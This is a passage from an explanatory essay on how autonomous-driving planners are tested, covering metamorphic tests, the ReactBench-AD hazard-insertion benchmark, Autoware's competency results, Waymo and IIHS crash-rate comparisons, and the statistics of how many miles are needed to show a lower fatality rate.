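*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) derived tests of this kind from German and Californian traffic rules. Language models turned each rule into a type of road, a change to the scene and an expected response. For example, if a red light appears as the car approaches a junction, the car should slow down. Image-editing software added the light to a real recording, and the researchers compared the driving software's output before and after the edit. They tested six small neural networks that choose a speed and steering angle. Depending on the network and the region, 9% to 28% of the tests found a violation.

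The researchers also showed 118 of these tests to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether each response was reasonable. The drivers' answers matched the test results 66.2% of the time. About half would have matched by chance, given how often responses failed the tests and how often drivers called them unreasonable.

Two of the disagreements show that a metamorphic test can depend on a disputed judgement about driving, or require too little. In one, the software added snow and the network kept its speed. The test counted this as a violation, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. In the other, the network slowed for a red light, which was all the test required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

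In *Decictor*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the opposite relation, that an irrelevant change shouldn't alter the car's path. They started from six scenes in which Apollo 7.0, Baidu's driving software, took a path they had judged optimal. Their program then added traffic cones and vehicles where these shouldn't affect that path. It divided the road into 2 m squares and flagged a scene if the original and new paths shared at most 60% of the squares that either crossed.

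Searching each of the six scenes for four hours produced 63.9 flagged cases in total, on average. The researchers unanimously judged the new path worse in 38.7 of them, or 61%. In one case, two obstacles near a junction exit made Apollo treat a 3.5 m lane as impassable for a car 2.1 m wide. In the other 39%, at least one reviewer did not consider the new path clearly worse. The method needs a starting scene where people agree on the best path, so it couldn't start from the van scene.

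### A hazard in the planned path

ReactBench-AD combines both kinds of check. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) took real driving scenes and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the images. They placed the object where the front bumper of the recorded car would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any difference between the planner's plans with and without the object came from the object.

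The tests used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, with cars travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. A plan counted as safe if it caused no at-fault collision and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stayed in the drivable area. The table gives the percentage of safe plans when the object was 2 seconds ahead. The first four planners build on vision-language models and the last two on video-generation models.

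| Planner | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 37.8 | 38.0 | 27.4 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 36.2 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Even in the best case, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Some planners hardly reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average.

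The main measure is how many more plans are safe when the planner can see the object than when it can't. A planner that always crawled would produce many safe plans but score zero on this measure, because its plans would be just as safe when it couldn't see the object.

Theodoridis and colleagues counted some of the collisions as unavoidable because braking at up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path could not prevent them. A car travelling at v needs v² ÷ 16 metres to stop at that rate, and an object t seconds ahead is about vt metres away, so the car can stop if v is below about 16t. For an object half a second ahead, the limit is 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. For one a full second ahead, it is 58 km/h, faster than any car in the test, so they found unavoidable cases only at half a second. These made up 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA ones at that distance. Leaving them out changed the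 main measure by at most 0.2 percentage points.

This definition allows no time to respond. A person who needed one second to respond would hit a stationary object one second ahead before braking. But at 40 km/h, the same person could stop for an object two seconds ahead, since 11 m would remain when braking began and the car would need less than 8 m to stop. The results in the table are therefore hard to excuse.

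Two checks make it unlikely that the planners ignored the inserted objects because the objects looked artificial. A standard object detector found 99.3% of them. The researchers also took 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed reported to the planner. With the vehicle two seconds ahead, the three planners they tested produced safe plans in only 23% to 29% of scenes.

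The two Alpamayo planners write out their reasoning before they plan. In tests with an inserted pedestrian, this reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, but most of the plans didn't brake hard enough. The main problem was too little braking in the plans, rather than a failure to recognise the hazard or choose an acceptable response.

A higher benchmark score didn't mean better reactions. ReCogDrive's NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 over three stages of training. At speeds below 20 km/h, showing it a stationary car two seconds ahead raised its share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. The largest drop, between the first and second stages, coincided with a change in the part of the planner that produces the trajectory, so training may not be the only cause.

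Theodoridis and colleagues then taught an earlier version of ReCogDrive to brake. Reinforcement learning was unpromising because the planner rarely proposed a safe plan to reward. Even with 32 plans per scene, only 1.3% of the groups would have reinforced a safe one. They instead wrote target trajectories that followed the recorded path and slowed at a constant rate to stop 1 m short of the object. If that required braking harder than 8 m/s², the trajectory used 8 m/s².

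After brief training on these targets, the gain from seeing the object, averaged over all four distances, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The training did not require proof that stopping 1 m short was the best response. Steering round the object might sometimes have been better, but a planner that learned to stop avoided many collisions.

ReactBench-AD tests a single four-second plan, so it can't show whether a planner would brake in time a moment later. It also covers only one kind of emergency. A planner could react perfectly to every inserted object and still wait behind the van indefinitely.

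### Fourteen driving skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a wider range of situations. They used simulation to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 competencies, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a vehicle cutting in. The system received the true positions of other road users, so perception errors could not cause a failure.

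The system attempted each of the 783 test cases three times. The researchers graded each case's difficulty by how hard the car had to brake compared with human drivers, and left out cases that required harder braking than people had been observed to use. The system passed a competency only if none of the runs testing it ended in a collision.

Autoware passed six of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

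| Competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Person crossing at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

Under this pass mark, a planner that crashes in 2.6% of runs gets the same result as one that crashes in 78.8%. Excessive caution doesn't affect the result, and Liu and colleagues report it separately. Autoware never hit the stopped vehicle, but in 67% of runs it kept a distance that they considered too large. At the crosswalk, in 71% of runs, it waited several seconds after the person had crossed.

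A planner that passes every test may still have a meaningful failure rate. Autoware had no collisions in the 84 cases with a stopped vehicle, which took 252 runs. If the true chance of a collision were 1.2% in each run, it would still have had about a 5% chance of that result. The researchers also tested a Tesla on a track, and it passed all ten cases. A car with a 26% chance of failing each case would also have about a 5% chance of passing all ten.

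In a second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic. Some of the other vehicles made dangerous moves more often than real drivers do, and the researchers corrected for this when they calculated the crash rate. They estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate in the area. In some crashes, Autoware had the right of way at a roundabout and didn't yield to a driver who was clearly going to enter anyway. The laps revealed a fault in ordinary driving, but the estimated crash rate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

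### Crash statistics

Once a fleet is on the road, its operator can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, without anyone having to judge individual manoeuvres. In its latest comparison, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
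|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The figures imply that Waymo vehicles had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues did in their peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. But the human mileage data don't record the time of day, so the comparison can't adjust for it.

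Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Errors in the correction are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for estimating how a fleet affects road safety, but it sets a lower standard than the careful and competent driver that regulators ask for.

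An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS found 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

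The researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they included only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was driving. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that a fleet needs an enormous mileage to say much about them. Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars have fewer than 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the US death rate per mile. If the true rate is r per mile and stays constant, the chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash is

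P = e^(−rm)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the developer needs enough miles that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of avoiding a fatal crash. Setting P to 0.05 gives

m = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Each fatal crash increases the distance needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
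| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet much safer than the limit could still have a fatal crash within 275 million miles. Its chance of avoiding one would be only 22% if its true rate were half the limit, and 74% if it were a tenth.

Waymo has now driven close to 275 million miles, but it says it has not yet gone far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile calculation applies only to a record with no fatal crashes, and Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

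A fleet needs far less driving to show that it reduces more common outcomes. With a human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, it would need to drive only about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a lower rate. This is why Waymo can report a clear reduction in serious injuries but not in deaths.

### When the software changes

The calculation is valid only if the crash rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a fatal crash, using ten versions of its planner for 27.5 million miles each. From the newest version's miles alone, the developer can conclude only that its fatal crash rate is below 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the original limit. The earlier miles count as evidence of the new version's safety only if the developer can assume that it is at least as safe as the old ones.

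Pooling miles across software versions can also hide a dangerous update. If the old versions had 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles over 90% of the distance and the new one had 3 over the remaining 10%, the combined rate would be 0.75. This is below the permitted rate of 1.09, even though the version now on the road has nearly three times that rate.

Waymo pools the miles driven by its releases because dividing them would make the results less certain. It notes that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and it evaluates each new release before deployment. Crash statistics can later show whether these evaluations have worked well overall, but they can't replace them, because a developer has to approve an update before it has a crash record.

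### Choosing between two safe plans

Crash statistics are also a poor guide to which manoeuvre a planner should learn. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a car should wait 10 seconds or 30 before passing a parked van, because the longer wait might give it a better view. If the crash risk were 1 in 10,000 after the shorter wait and 1 in 20,000 after the longer one (both figures are invented), the developer would need about 470,000 passes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. If a car met such a van once every 1,000 miles, that would take 470 million miles of driving for each waiting time.

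Even that much driving would measure only the difference in crash risk, not the passenger's delay or the queue behind the car. Liu and colleagues mention that Cruise's driverless cars reportedly blocked junctions in San Francisco, causing severe disruption that would not appear in a crash count. If both policies were equally safe, the crash record would give the developer no reason to prefer either.
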